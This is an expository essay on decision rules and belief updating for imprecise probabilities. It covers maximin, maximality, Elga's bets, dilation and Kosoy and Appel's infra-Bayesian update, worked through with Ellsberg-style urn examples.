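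As the credal set shrinks, the three elimination rules, unlike the maximin rule, never permit an option they ruled out before. The maximin rule usually selects a single option even when the agent knows nothing, so its choice doesn't indicate how much the agent knows.

### Tossing a coin

Now suppose the agent can also toss a fair coin and take A on heads and B on tails. For any p, the expected payoff is p/2 + (1 − p)/2, or 50 cents. This is more than C pays, so the agent now rejects C under every rule.

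| Rule | Choice from A, B and C | Choice with the coin toss added |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Maximin | C | Coin toss |
| Minimax regret | C | Coin toss |
| Hurwicz | C if α > 5/8, A or B if α < 5/8 | Coin toss if α > 1/2, A or B if α < 1/2 |
| E-admissibility | A or B | A, B or coin toss |
| Maximality | A, B or C | A, B or coin toss |
| Interval dominance | A, B or C | A, B or coin toss |

E-admissibility and maximality agree whenever the agent can randomise between its options in any proportions. If an option isn't best under any distribution in the set, then under each distribution some alternative beats it, though not always the same one. By John von Neumann's minimax theorem, a single mixture of the alternatives then beats it under every distribution in the set. This requires the credal set to be closed. Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues show that if it isn't, comparing options in pairs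 can fail to identify the ones that are best under some distribution.

The coin also has to be independent of the ball. If half the balls are red and the coin lands heads exactly when the ball is black, the agent never wins. The agent also has to stick to the coin's result, because after heads it holds A, which a maximin agent would rather swap for C.

### The Gilboa–Schmeidler theorem

Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, the working paper behind their 1989 article, derive the maximin rule from conditions on an agent's preferences. The agent chooses between *acts*, each of which gives a lottery with known odds in every state of the world. Mixing two acts means mixing their lotteries state by state. An even mixture of A and B, for example, gives a half chance of $1 whether the ball is red or black, just like the coin toss. There are six axioms:

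- *Weak order.* The agent can compare any two acts, and its preferences are transitive.
- *Certainty independence.* The agent prefers f to g exactly when it prefers a mixture of f and h to the same mixture of g and h, for any act h that gives the same lottery in every state.
- *Continuity.* If f is better than g and g is better than h, then some mixture of f and h is better than g and another is worse.
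- *Monotonicity.* If f gives at least as good a lottery as g in every state, then f is at least as good as g.
- *Uncertainty aversion.* If the agent is indifferent between f and g, it considers any mixture of them at least as good as either.
- *Non-degeneracy.* The agent isn't indifferent between all acts.

Certainty independence weakens an axiom of orthodox theory that allows h to be any act. The maximin agent violates the orthodox axiom. It is indifferent between A and B, so the axiom requires it to stay indifferent when each is mixed equally with B. But an even mixture of A and B has a lower expectation of 50 cents, while B mixed with itself is still B, with a lower expectation of 30 cents. The mixture of A and B does better because it hedges the bet on red. A constant option such as C can't hedge A or B, so an even mixture of either one with C has a lower expectation of 37.5 cents. A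 further axiom, uncertainty aversion, says that hedging never makes things worse.

The theorem is that an agent satisfies the first five axioms if and only if it ranks acts by their lowest expected utility over some nonempty, closed, convex set of probability distributions. The utilities are unique once we fix a zero and a unit, and the set is unique if and only if the agent also satisfies non-degeneracy.

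The proof first uses standard expected utility theory to assign utilities to lotteries. Every act f is as good as some constant act, and L(f) is the utility of that constant act. By monotonicity, L(f) is at least the smallest payoff in f. By certainty independence, multiplying all payoffs by a positive number multiplies L(f) by that number, and adding a constant to them adds it to L(f). Uncertainty aversion gives L(f + g) ≥ L(f) + L(g) when L(f) = L(g). The inequality also holds when the two values differ, because adding a constant to one act makes them equal. L therefore has the three properties of a lower expectation, and a separating hyperplane argument gives the credal set.

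The theorem gives limited support to the maximin rule, because its first axiom already excludes agents that can't compare some options. An agent that uses maximality has no preference between A and C, but it isn't indifferent either, since raising C to 46 cents wouldn't make it prefer C. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Mark Kaplan argued that such gaps in preference can be obligatory, because filling them would mean not "giving evidence its due".

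The theorem also doesn't settle whether the set is the agent's belief or only a description of its choices. Gilboa and Schmeidler offer two interpretations. The set may contain the probabilities that an agent with too little information considers possible. Or it may contain the possible distributions in a statistical problem, and the axioms then support Abraham Wald's older rule of choosing the option whose worst case is best.

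Choices alone can't always reveal a belief. Suppose an agent knows nothing about the urn, so that p can be anything from 0 to 1, and uses the Hurwicz rule with α = 0.7. It values any bet on the colour at 0.7 times the worse payoff plus 0.3 times the better one. A maximin agent with the set [0.3, 0.7] gives every such bet the same value, because its worst distribution puts 0.7 on the worse colour. The two agents make the same choices about the colour, even though only one has evidence about the urn. To tell them apart, we'd need information besides these choices, such as what each agent has learned about the urn.

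### Elga's pair of bets

Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, argues that a perfectly rational agent has exact probabilities, because there is no acceptable rule for how an agent without them should act. He tests this with two bets on a proposition H, such as rain tomorrow. The bet against H loses $10 if H is true and wins $15 otherwise. The bet on H wins $15 if H is true and loses $10 otherwise. A bookmaker offers the agent the bet against H and, immediately after the agent accepts or rejects it, offers the bet on H. The agent knows all this in advance, cares only about money and learns nothing about H between the two offers. The agent's probability p for H ranges from 0.1 to 0.8.

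| Bets accepted | Expected gain | Lower expectation | Upper expectation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neither | 0 | $0 | $0 |
| Only the bet against H | 15 − 25p | −$5 | $12.50 |
| Only the bet on H | 25p − 10 | −$7.50 | $10 |
| Both | 5 | $5 | $5 |

A myopic maximin agent considers each bet as though it were the only one. It rejects the bet against H to avoid a lower expectation of −$5, and then rejects the bet on H to avoid one of −$7.50. It ends up with nothing when it could have had $5 for certain by accepting both. Elga thinks that no rational agent would reject both bets, whatever it believes about H.

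An agent that evaluates whole policies compares the four rows of the table and accepts both bets. A maximin agent that doesn't evaluate whole policies will also accept both if it can foresee its later choice. If it has accepted the bet against H, adding the bet on H raises its lower expectation from −$5 to $5, so it will accept. If it has rejected the bet against H, it will reject the bet on H too. Accepting the first offer therefore leads to $5 and rejecting it leads to $0, so the agent accepts.

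Elga originally listed Gilboa and Schmeidler's maximin rule among those that allow an agent to reject both bets. Elga (2012), in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp*, withdrew this criticism, crediting Teddy Seidenfeld, Nils-Eric Sahlin and Paul Weirich. He added that the rule has surprising consequences elsewhere, such as sometimes requiring an agent to pay to avoid relevant information. Grilo (2026), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, still endorses the original argument's conclusion and links to the errata.

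An agent that follows E-admissibility or maximality can still end up rejecting both bets, even if it plans ahead. When the agent compares whole policies, both rules permit accepting both bets or either one alone, but not rejecting both. The agent may therefore reject the bet against H while planning to accept the bet on H. But when the bet on H is offered, its expected gain ranges from −$7.50 to $10 across the set of probabilities, so both rules permit the agent to reject it too.

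One repair Elga considers is for the agent to narrow its beliefs to fit its choices. After rejecting the bet against H, it would drop every probability below 0.6, and then it would accept the bet on H. But by the same reasoning, an agent would become more confident of rain after putting on a raincoat, without any new evidence about the weather. Another repair is for the agent to keep its beliefs and follow its plan. Elga objects that an agent that has rejected the bet against H and one that was never offered it face the same payoffs from the bet on H, so if both care only about money, there is no reason why only one of them should have to accept.

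Elga also rejects rules that replace the interval with its midpoint. If the evidence is too vague to fix a probability, he argues, it shouldn't fix the value of a ticket that pays $100 if H is true at exactly $45. Under the maximin rule, the agent would pay at most $10 for the ticket and sell one for no less than $80, so the rule doesn't reduce the interval to one price.

Critics of Elga's argument have defended the permissive rules. Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, argue that Elga's assumptions are too strong and that an agent with imprecise beliefs can make reasonable sequences of decisions. They also object that a similar argument would show that no two goods are ever incomparable. Chandler, in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*, argues that Elga hasn't ruled out every promising rule for sets of probabilities. Anthony DiGiovanni, who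 defends maximality in the online essay *Should you go with your best guess?* (2025), denies that a rational agent must ignore the options it has already turned down.

The dispute depends on whether a past choice can give an agent a reason to act. When the bet on H arrives, it is too late to accept both bets, so an agent that considers only future consequences has no reason to follow its plan. An agent using a permissive rule is guaranteed to accept at least one bet only if it treats its plan as binding. Elga's example shows that applying a permissive rule separately to each decision can make an agent miss a certain gain, but it doesn't show that beliefs must be exact.

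### Is the maximin rule too pessimistic?

A maximin agent that knows nothing about the urn would choose a guaranteed cent over a $1 bet on either colour, because the lower expectation of each bet is $0.

The Hurwicz rule can be less cautious than this. According to Denœux, Kenneth Arrow and Hurwicz showed that, under total ignorance, a few plausible axioms make the choice depend only on each option's best and worst payoffs. An α below 1/2 would explain the minority of Ellsberg's respondents who preferred the unknown urn. But such an agent values A above the coin toss between A and B, so it violates uncertainty aversion.

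Vanessa Kosoy defends the maximin rule on the grounds that it maximizes the agent's guaranteed expected payoff. This guarantee is the lower expectation, and it holds if the true distribution is in the set. She compares the set to a theory in logic, which leaves some questions open. An agent that assumes the worst about those questions counts only on gains it can prove from the theory.

She also argues that the rule is pessimistic only about what the agent can't learn. An infra-Bayesian agent assigns ordinary probabilities to many hypotheses, each of which is a set. One hypothesis might put an upper limit on the chance of a stroke in the next few seconds. An agent that learns this hypothesis doesn't have to plan for an imminent stroke, even though other sets would allow one. Kosoy has looked for alternatives to the maximin rule, but she found that requiring an agent to be able to learn some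 natural classes of hypotheses constrains these alternatives surprisingly strongly.

A related worry is that a large enough set gives every option the same terrible worst case. Suppose a meteor might strike and make all payoffs worthless. If the set includes a distribution under which the strike is certain, every option has a lower expectation of 0, and the maximin agent is indifferent between 45 cents and nothing.

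Probabilities over hypotheses can solve this problem. Suppose the agent assigns probability 0.9 to the hypothesis that the meteor will strike and 0.1 to the hypothesis that the urn will pay out as usual. The lower expectations are then 4.5 cents for C and 3 cents each for A and B, so the agent still prefers C. The meteor hypothesis has the same effect on every option, so it doesn't change their ranking.

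This works because the agent can't affect the meteor. If every hypothesis allows any option to cause a disaster, all the lower expectations are still equally bad. The solution also brings back exact probabilities, this time for the hypotheses. Someone who is unsure about the hypotheses too might find these no easier to justify than exact probabilities for the ball.

The essay *Knightian uncertainty* makes almost the opposite complaint, that the maximin rule isn't cautious enough. In its example, an agent faces one of two boxes without knowing which, and must choose drawer A or drawer B. In both boxes, drawer A has a 99% chance of losing $1,000 and a 1% chance of a large prize, which is $99,300 in box 1 and $99,500 in box 2. Drawer B pays $2 in box 1 and $10 in box 2. Drawer A's expected payoff is $3 in box 1 and $5 in box 2, so its lower expectation is $3, compared with $2 for drawer B. The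 maximin agent therefore chooses drawer A and will almost certainly lose $1,000. The essay concludes that the rule guards against one type of uncertainty and "then gambles against the rest".

This is a fair description of the rule, but the agent's choice to gamble depends on its being sure of the 1% chance. If the chance could be as low as 0.9%, the lower expectation of drawer A would fall to −$97.30, and the agent would choose drawer B. An agent that distrusts the odds can represent its doubts in the credal set, while one that trusts the odds but dislikes large losses can assign those losses a larger negative utility. The example does refute the idea that a maximin agent always does well in the worst case.

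### Does maximality permit too much?

Maximality avoids worst-case reasoning, but critics object that it often rules out almost no options. DiGiovanni discusses the philosopher Andreas Mogensen's comparison of giving to the Against Malaria Foundation with giving to the Make-a-Wish Foundation. Distributing bednets might increase population growth, which could affect natural resources, wild animals, technology and perhaps the survival of civilisation. The bednets are better overall under some plausible probabilities and worse under others, so maximality permits a donor who cares impartially about all the consequences to give to either charity.

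DiGiovanni accepts this verdict and attributes it to how ambitious the goal is. With a more ordinary goal, such as avoiding serious injury, maximality gives the usual advice, because wandering blindly in the road is not safer than using the pavement under any plausible distribution. When the rule permits several options, the agent can choose between them for other reasons, such as a duty to address an ongoing atrocity. DiGiovanni also thinks that making our beliefs more exact just because we want more guidance would be motivated reasoning.

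DiGiovanni argues against acting on an average of the distributions in the set, because the weights would be as hard to justify as a single probability and the average would hide the agent's lack of reasons for choosing the weights. Defenders of best guesses point out that skilled forecasters beat chance with exact probabilities, even on difficult geopolitical questions. DiGiovanni answers that this doesn't show how exact our beliefs should be about the distant future, where nobody has a comparable record.

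But the endpoints of an interval can be as arbitrary as a single number. DiGiovanni concedes that our beliefs are too vague for any exact boundary, but defends the set as the less arbitrary model. *Defusing cluelessness with degrees of justification* uses the same vagueness to argue against maximality. If no sharp line separates plausible from implausible distributions, it argues, options may be justified to different degrees, and unanimity among the distributions in the set can't be the only standard for judging consequences. In a discussion of *Reasons to Act on Your Best Guess*, a critique of the case for imprecise beliefs, the reply was that critics still hadn't addressed the original intuition that any determinate answer would be arbitrary.

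The urn shows why vague boundaries are a problem for maximality. Suppose the agent can take A or a certain 31 cents. With p in [0.3, 0.7], maximality permits both, because A has the lower expected payoff when p is below 0.31 and the higher one when p is above it. If the interval started at 0.32 instead, maximality would require A. Raising the lower bound by 0.02 therefore changes whether the agent may turn down A, even though A's expected payoff could be 39 cents more than the certain payment and is at most one cent less. DiGiovanni's reply about ambitious goals doesn't help here, since the agent only wants to win money on one draw.

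Minimax regret depends on these sizes. A's largest regret is one cent and the certain payment's is 39 cents, so the agent takes A no matter where the exact boundary lies. DiGiovanni lists the rule among the ideas worth investigating when maximality gives little guidance. A commenter on his essay pointed to work by Joseph Halpern and Samantha Leung, who give each distribution in the set a weight. With weighted regrets, distributions near a vague boundary can count for less without being excluded. The agent then has to choose the weights, and its ranking of two options can still change when a third becomes available.

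## Learning from evidence without reversing one's plans

An agent with a single distribution learns by conditioning, which removes the outcomes its evidence excludes and rescales the remaining probabilities to sum to 1. The obvious extension to a credal set is *member-by-member updating*, which conditions each distribution in the set. For a set C and evidence E, the new set contains P(· | E) for every P in C with P(E) > 0. Economists also call this "full Bayesian updating", and *A Rule for Updating Ambiguous Beliefs* derives it from axioms about decisions.

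It often works well. Rinard (2013), in *Against Radical Credal Imprecision*, describes an urn in which either all the marbles are green or exactly a tenth of them are. If a distribution gives "all green" probability p, then drawing a green marble changes this to

p / (p + (1 − p)/10).

An agent whose probabilities for "all green" range from 0.2 to 0.6 moves to about [0.71, 0.94] after drawing one green marble. If it puts the marble back and draws green again, the interval rises and narrows again, as it should, to about [0.96, 0.99].

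### Belief inertia

Rinard's own agent has no information about which kind of urn it faces, so it starts with the interval [0, 1]. The formula leaves 0 at 0 and 1 at 1, and every value in between is the result of updating some other value in between. The interval therefore remains [0, 1], even after four billion green marbles.

Removing the endpoints doesn't help. For every n, the open interval (0, 1) contains a distribution that starts at 1/(10ⁿ + 1) and reaches only 1/2 after n green marbles, along with others that are still below 1/2.

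Rinard concludes that ignorance shouldn't be represented by [0, 1]. She also argues for this by comparing two other urns, one that the agent knows to be all green and one it knows nothing about. The agent should be more confident of drawing green from the known urn. On the usual reading of credal sets, this means that every distribution in the set must make green more likely from the known urn, so none can give green from the unknown urn a probability of 1. A similar comparison with an urn known to hold a million marbles, all green except one, excludes probabilities very close to 1.

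Rinard suggests that an interval such as [0.00001, 0.99999] could describe the agent's attitude. If the agent started with this interval in the first example, seven green marbles would raise its lower bound for "all green" to 0.99. Rinard admits that any exact endpoints would be arbitrary, so she uses the interval only to exclude the numbers outside it.

But narrower intervals aren't always enough. *Ambiguity, Coherence and Performance* (Peden, Radzvilas and colleagues, 2025) points out that a set running from 0.1 to 0.9 also never narrows if the distributions at its ends ignore the evidence. Excluding such distributions has a drawback too. With the priors that statisticians normally use for a coin of unknown bias, the agent is certain before the first toss that an endless series of tosses will include at least one head, although nothing it knows about the coin supports this.

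### Dilation

Evidence can also make a precise probability imprecise, an effect called *dilation*. Suppose somebody tosses a fair coin and separately draws a ball from an urn of red and black balls in unknown proportions. Every distribution in the agent's set gives heads a probability of 1/2, but the probability of red, q, varies across the set and takes every value from 0 to 1. A reliable friend who has seen both results then tells the agent that the coin landed heads if and only if the ball is red.

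This leaves heads with a red ball, which had probability q/2, and tails with a black ball, which had probability (1 − q)/2. These sum to 1/2, so the new probability of heads is q. The agent's probability for heads has spread from exactly 1/2 to the whole interval [0, 1]. If the friend had instead said that the coin landed heads exactly if the ball is black, the new probability would be 1 − q, which also ranges over [0, 1]. The agent knows in advance that either message will have this effect.

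This is a problem for a maximin agent. Suppose it holds a bet that pays $100 on heads and can exchange it for $40 after hearing the message. The bet's lower expectation is $50 now but will be $0 after either message, so the agent will take the $40. If it foresees this, it will pay up to $10 not to hear the message. An agent that has a single distribution and cares only about money would never pay to avoid free evidence.

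The spread seems reasonable. After the message, "heads" and "red" are true in the same cases, so they must have the same probability. If the agent kept heads at 1/2, it would have to set red to 1/2 too, and it would have learned the odds of drawing red from an unknown urn by tossing a coin. It is harder to defend the agent's willingness to pay to avoid the message.

The worst case is q = 0 after one message and q = 1 after the other. No single distribution makes heads improbable after both messages, but the agent uses a different distribution after each.

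### Reversing a plan

The same switch between worst cases can make an agent abandon a plan. Ellsberg also described an urn with 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Suppose somebody draws a ball and tells the agent whether it is yellow. If it is, the agent receives $1. Otherwise, the agent chooses between a $1 bet on red and a $1 bet on black.

Before the draw, the agent compares two plans. The plan to choose black wins on black or yellow, which has probability 2/3 whatever the mix. The plan to choose red wins on red or yellow, which has probability 1/3 + y, where y is the probability of yellow. Since y could be anything from 0 to 2/3, the lower expectation of the second plan is only 1/3 of a dollar, so the maximin agent plans to choose black.

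Now the agent learns that the ball isn't yellow. Conditioning every distribution gives red a probability of (1/3)/(1 − y), which ranges from 1/3 to 1, so black's ranges from 0 to 2/3. The lower expectations are now 1/3 for red and 0 for black, so the agent chooses red. It has abandoned its plan even though it knew it might learn this. Before the draw, it would have paid up to 33 cents to bind itself to the plan.

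The worst case for black after the update is the urn with 60 yellow balls, where a bet on black can't win. But in that urn the agent would probably have received $1 for a yellow ball. Member-by-member updating removes this prize from the calculation. It also rescales each distribution separately, so the calculation no longer reflects how improbable "not yellow" was in that urn.

### The infra-Bayesian update

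For each distribution, Kosoy and Appel's update keeps the original probabilities of the outcomes that are still possible, without rescaling them, and adds the payoff expected from the excluded outcomes as a constant.

The result is an *a-measure*, a probability distribution μ multiplied by a weight λ ≥ 0, together with a constant payoff b ≥ 0. (The "a" stands for "affine".) An a-measure gives a payoff f the value

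λE_μ[f] + b.

The agent judges each option by its smallest value over all the a-measures in the set. An ordinary distribution is an a-measure with weight 1 and constant 0.

For the urn, "not yellow" leaves 1/3 on red and 2/3 − y on black, and the prize for yellow adds a constant of y:

| Black and yellow balls | Left on red | Left on black | Constant | Value of choosing red | Value of choosing black |
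| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60 black | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| 30 of each | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| 60 yellow | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 1 | 2/3 |

Black is worth 2/3 in every row, and the smallest value for red is 1/3. The two plans had these same values before the draw, so the agent keeps to its plan and chooses black.

A final step puts the values back on a standard scale, where a payoff of 0 everywhere has value 0 and a payoff of 1 everywhere has value 1. It subtracts one constant from the whole set and multiplies everything by one positive number, which doesn't affect how the agent ranks its options. In the table, these two values are already 0 and 1, so this step changes nothing.

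If the set contains only one distribution, this step cancels the constant, leaving ordinary conditioning. An infra-Bayesian agent with a single a-measure made the same choices as a Bayesian agent in the simulations of *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*. The update also maps straight lines to straight lines, so the program only has to update the corners of a set.

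### Why the updated set is usually not crisp

A belief is *crisp* if it is an ordinary credal set, without weights or constant payoffs. Updating a crisp belief usually produces one that isn't crisp. Each distribution gets a weight equal to the probability it assigned to the evidence, and a constant equal to the payoff expected under that distribution from the excluded outcomes. These weights and constants usually differ between distributions, so rescaling the whole set by a single number can't make all the weights 1 and all the constants 0.

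The urn shows this if yellow pays 50 cents instead of $1. Let r be the payoff on red and k the payoff on black, both between 0 and 1. After "not yellow", the value of a choice in an urn with probability y of yellow is

r/3 + (2/3 − y)k + y/2.

The worst urn has no yellow balls if k is below 1/2 and no black balls if k is above 1/2. The smallest value is therefore r/3 + (2/3) × min(k, 1/2). Multiplying by 3/2 gives r/2 + min(k, 1/2).

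A 50-cent bet on black is then worth 50 cents, but so is a $1 bet on black. No credal set can produce these values, because doubling a payoff always doubles its lower expectation. (When yellow pays $1, the updated belief happens to be crisp. Only the first row of the table matters, because moving to another row takes weight away from black and adds the same amount to the constant, which can't lower the value of any choice as long as no payoff exceeds $1.)

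### Sets of a-measures and concave functionals

The earlier result that lower expectations determine a credal set has a more general version for a-measures. A *functional* here is a rule h that assigns a number to every payoff between 0 and 1. It is *monotone* if raising a payoff never lowers its value. It is *concave* if a mixture of two payoffs is worth at least the corresponding mixture of their values:

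h(tf + (1 − t)g) ≥ t·h(f) + (1 − t)·h(g), for t between 0 and 1.

Suppose that h assigns 0 to the payoff 0 and 1 to the payoff 1, and that changing a payoff changes its value under h by at most a fixed multiple of the change. Then h gives each payoff its smallest value over some set of a-measures with bounded weights if and only if h is monotone and concave.

We can see why from the graph of h. Each a-measure is a plane above the space of payoffs, with the weighted probabilities as its slopes and the constant as its height at zero. The minimum of several planes is concave. Conversely, every point on a concave graph has a plane that touches the graph there and lies on or above it everywhere else. If h is monotone, we can choose planes whose slopes are never negative, so the planes are a-measures. Mathematicians call this correspondence *Legendre–Fenchel duality*.

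Different sets can have the same functional. Kosoy and Appel make the match between sets and functionals one-to-one by adding to each set everything that never changes a minimum, including some objects with negative weights.

A single distribution has a linear functional, so this generalises probability theory by replacing "linear" with "concave". Crisp beliefs are an intermediate case, because their functionals are lower expectations, which scale with the payoff but needn't be linear.

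### The dynamic consistency theorem

Kosoy and Appel prove in their *dynamic consistency theorem* that updating alone never gives the agent reason to regret a plan. Suppose the agent updates on a history and calculates the constants from its utility function and from what its policy does everywhere else. It then ranks any two continuations as it would initially have ranked the policies containing them, including ties.

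This follows from an equation that relates the two values of a policy:

value before = c + s × value after.

Here c is the value the policy would have had if every outcome after the observed history had utility 0, and s is how much this value would rise if every such outcome had utility 1 instead. Neither number depends on how the agent continues, so the ranking of continuations stays the same as long as s is positive. If s is 0, nothing the agent does after this history can affect its worst case, and the update fails, just as conditioning on an event of probability 0 does.

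For a single distribution, s is the probability of the evidence, but for a set it measures how much the payoffs after the evidence can change the worst-case expected payoff. In the urn, s is 1 if yellow pays $1, 2/3 if it pays 50 cents and 1/3 if it pays nothing.

The theorem shows that an agent that wants to keep its plans can do so by updating as it goes, instead of returning to its original beliefs at every choice. It doesn't show that an agent ought to keep its plans, because Kosoy and Appel designed the update to make this equation hold. They also wanted to use the update on problems such as counterfactual mugging, where an agent has to pay for a benefit it would have received if a coin had landed the other way.

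### Is the result still a belief?

This consistency has a price. The updated belief depends on the agent's utility function and on what happens in the branches the evidence has excluded. If the agent could have turned down the prize for yellow, its belief after "not yellow" would also depend on whether it would have done so. Here is what the agent believes about the same urn, after the same evidence, for three different prizes:

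| Prize for yellow | Updated value of r on red and k on black | $1 on red | $1 on black |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $1 | r/3 + 2k/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| 50 cents | r/2 + min(k, 1/2) | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Nothing | r | 1 | 0 |

With no prize for yellow, the agent acts as though the ball were certainly red. It would even take a $1 bet on red over a guaranteed 99 cents. This choice made sense before the draw, when the bet on red had a lower expectation of 33.3 cents and an offer of 99 cents for any ball that isn't yellow had one of 33 cents, because all 60 non-red balls might be yellow. But it seems strange to say the agent has learned that the ball is red.

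With a $1 prize, the agent acts on the urn that made "not yellow" most probable. Gilboa and Schmeidler's *Updating Ambiguous Beliefs* gives axioms for such a *maximum likelihood* rule. Dempster's rule also gives 1/3 and 2/3 here. Kosoy also credits Gilboa and Schmeidler with an equivalent of the infra-Bayesian update, stated in terms of preferences instead of a-measures. She considers the connection with reinforcement learning to be her and Appel's main contribution.

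No rule that depends only on the evidence could preserve the agent's plans in every case. Before the draw, a maximin agent plans to choose black if yellow pays $1 and red if yellow pays nothing. Once it learns "not yellow", it has the same evidence and the same two bets in both cases. Such a rule would therefore lead it to choose the same bet in both, reversing one of the plans unless the agent is indifferent. This is a version of Elga's objection that agents who face the same future payoffs should have the same reasons to act, a principle that an infra-Bayesian agent has to reject.

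When a critic suggested that some fact about the world should determine which a-measures an agent uses, Kosoy replied that we can treat the a-measures as a fuzzy property of the true distribution. A crisp belief is a set that either contains the true distribution or doesn't, and the maximin rule's guarantee holds only if it does. If the belief isn't crisp, the guarantee varies with the true distribution.

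In one of her examples, recast here as a coin toss, the set is built from two a-measures. One puts a weight of 3 on tails, the other puts a weight of 1 on heads, and both constants are 0. The agent has 50 cents and can bet any part of it at even odds. It does best by betting 25 cents on heads, which leaves it with 75 cents on heads and 25 cents on tails. Since tails counts three times, both a-measures value this bet at 75 cents. The agent is therefore guaranteed the full 75 cents if heads is certain, but only a third of that if tails is. We might say that heads fits the belief fully and tails fits it only partly. An agent with a crisp belief would have no reason to bet only part of its money here, because the value of such a bet rises or falls in proportion to the stake.

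This makes sense of a belief that was never crisp, but is less convincing for one that stops being crisp when the agent updates. The prize for yellow gives no evidence for any claim about the urn's contents, even a fuzzy one. It seems better to say that the agent's belief about the urn is still its original credal set together with "not yellow". The a-measures then combine this belief with what the agent needs to know about the excluded branches to carry out its plan. Kosoy herself doubts that a good update rule is essential in practice, and thinks good learning algorithms may matter more.

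### Other ways to learn

Philosophers have mostly looked for rules that avoid inertia. *Alpha Cut* takes the highest probability that any distribution in the set assigned to the evidence, discards every distribution that assigned it less than α times that value, and conditions the rest on the evidence. In Rinard's urn with α = 0.75, drawing one green marble eliminates every distribution that assigned "all green" a probability below about 0.72. Conditioning the others raises the lower bound to 0.96, so an agent that started with the interval [0, 1] for "all green" is almost sure of it after a single draw.

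Peden and colleagues think this is too fast. With the same α, an agent that knows nothing about a coin concludes that it isn't fair after seeing it land heads once. In their version of the rule, the agent then stops learning. Its interval for heads jumps to [0.75, 1] and stays there even if the next 199 tosses are also heads, because the upper bound can't rise any further and the lower bound is fixed at three-quarters of the upper bound.

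They also describe a sure loss. After three heads and one tail, their agent has lower probability bounds of about 0.74 for heads and 0.72 for tails. It pays 60 cents for a bet that returns $1 on heads and another 60 cents for a bet that returns $1 on tails, spending $1.20 to win $1.

The loss and the later standstill seem to come from making a separate cut for each bet. A single cut based on the tosses would leave one set of distributions, and no distribution can give heads and tails probabilities that sum to more than 1. A cut based on the whole record would also eliminate a distribution that gives heads a fixed chance of 0.75, since 200 heads in a row would be almost impossible under that distribution. The hasty conclusion from one toss would remain.

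Alpha Cut can also reverse plans. In Ellsberg's urn with α = 0.75, learning "not yellow" leaves only the distributions that gave yellow a probability of at most 1/4. After updating, the lowest probability is 5/9 for black and 1/3 for red, so the agent chooses black. That was its plan if yellow pays $1, but if yellow pays nothing, it had planned to choose red.

Peden and colleagues prefer *Calibration*, which they base on the work of Henry Kyburg and Jon Williamson. It sets the agent's interval from known frequencies instead of updating a set of priors. For a coin of unknown bias, the agent uses a confidence interval, a standard statistical range for the bias given the tosses so far. The agent can start at [0, 1] and still learn. At the significance level Peden and colleagues use for betting, the interval is [0.25, 1] after one head, which includes a fair coin, and about [0.995, 1] after 292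 heads in a row.

In *Ambiguous Decisions in Bayesianism and Imprecise Probability*, Radzvilas, Peden and De Pretis tested how well different decision rules do at betting. In each test, a program played 1,000 games with a coin of fixed but unknown bias, seeing four new tosses before each bet. They report that a Bayesian program with a flat prior earned more overall than programs that updated a wide set of probabilities member by member, whichever of nine decision rules those programs used. It was also better at avoiding net losses, even though some of the others could refuse to bet.

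The programs with wide sets learned too slowly. The most extreme distributions in those sets were equivalent to starting with a record of 99 heads and one tail, or of one head and 99 tails. Suppose a coin with a 0.9 chance of heads has landed heads in eight of nine tosses, and a $1 bet on heads costs 70 cents. The Bayesian program gives heads a probability of 0.82 and buys the bet. In the wide set, the probability of heads still ranges from 0.08 to 0.98, and a program that applies the Hurwicz rule with a weight of 3/4 on the upper expectation bets on tails.

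Radzvilas and colleagues call this the *ambiguity dilemma*: a wider set represents ignorance better but leads to worse bets. According to Peden and colleagues, Alpha Cut still faces this dilemma, but one version of Calibration roughly matches the Bayesian program. These results cover only one kind of problem, independent tosses with a fixed bias, which suits a flat prior well. They provide little evidence about worlds without a stable pattern, which were Kosoy's reason for using sets.

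Calibration still doesn't prevent an agent from reversing its plans. The agent could judge its choices as a whole sequence, as with Elga's two bets. Peden and colleagues object that it would then have to remember its earlier choices, whereas a Bayesian agent can forget them and still avoid a sure loss. An infra-Bayesian agent doesn't need to separately record how much it stood to gain in branches that are no longer possible, because the constants in its a-measures already include this. But to calculate those constants, it has to know what it would have done in those branches.

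## From sets of distributions to sets of environments

A bet on one of Ellsberg's urns has no effect on which ball is drawn. The same credal set over the colours therefore applies to every bet, and the bets differ only in their payoffs. An agent that acts on its surroundings, however, affects what it will observe. If it draws from urn II first, no history that starts with a draw from urn I can happen, so we can assign probabilities to histories only once we know the agent's policy.

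The agent has to keep track of which distributions go with which policy, because if it pooled them all in one set, the lower expectation over that set would be the same whatever the agent did. A *belief function over policies* does this. In the simplest case it is a map Θ that takes a policy π and returns a set Θ(π) of distributions over histories. For a maximin agent, the value of a policy is the lower expectation of the total reward over Θ(π). Suppose again that the agent draws twice for $100 per red ball and that urn I holds at most 25 red balls. The policy of always choosing urn II has only one distribution in its set, and its value is $100. The value is $75 for switching to urn I after a black ball and $0 for always choosing urn I.

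A set of environments always gives us such a map. We let each environment interact with a policy π and collect the resulting distributions. If these form a credal set for every policy, Gelb calls the map a *crisp causal law*. A *causal hypothesis* is more general and also allows weights and constant payoffs.

Going the other way is harder. Given one set of distributions for each policy, there may be no set of environments that produces them all, or there may be many, as with degrees of belief and their core.

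### One distribution for each policy

Suppose Θ returns a single distribution for each policy. This map comes from an environment exactly when, for every history h, h has the same probability under any two policies that take all the actions in h.

An environment has to satisfy this condition because its responses depend only on the history and the latest action. The condition is also sufficient. Let q(h) be the probability of h under every policy that takes the actions in h. We can then define the chance of observation o, after history h and action a, as

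q(hao) / q(h).

Under any policy that takes action a after history h, the probabilities of the possible continuations hao add up to q(h). Dividing each by q(h) therefore gives the chances of the observations o, which add up to 1. For instance, when urn I holds 25 red balls, "urn II, black" has probability 1/2 and "urn II, black, urn I, red" has probability 1/8. The ratio is 1/4, the chance of drawing red from urn I. If q(h) is 0, the history never happens, so the environment's response to it can be anything.

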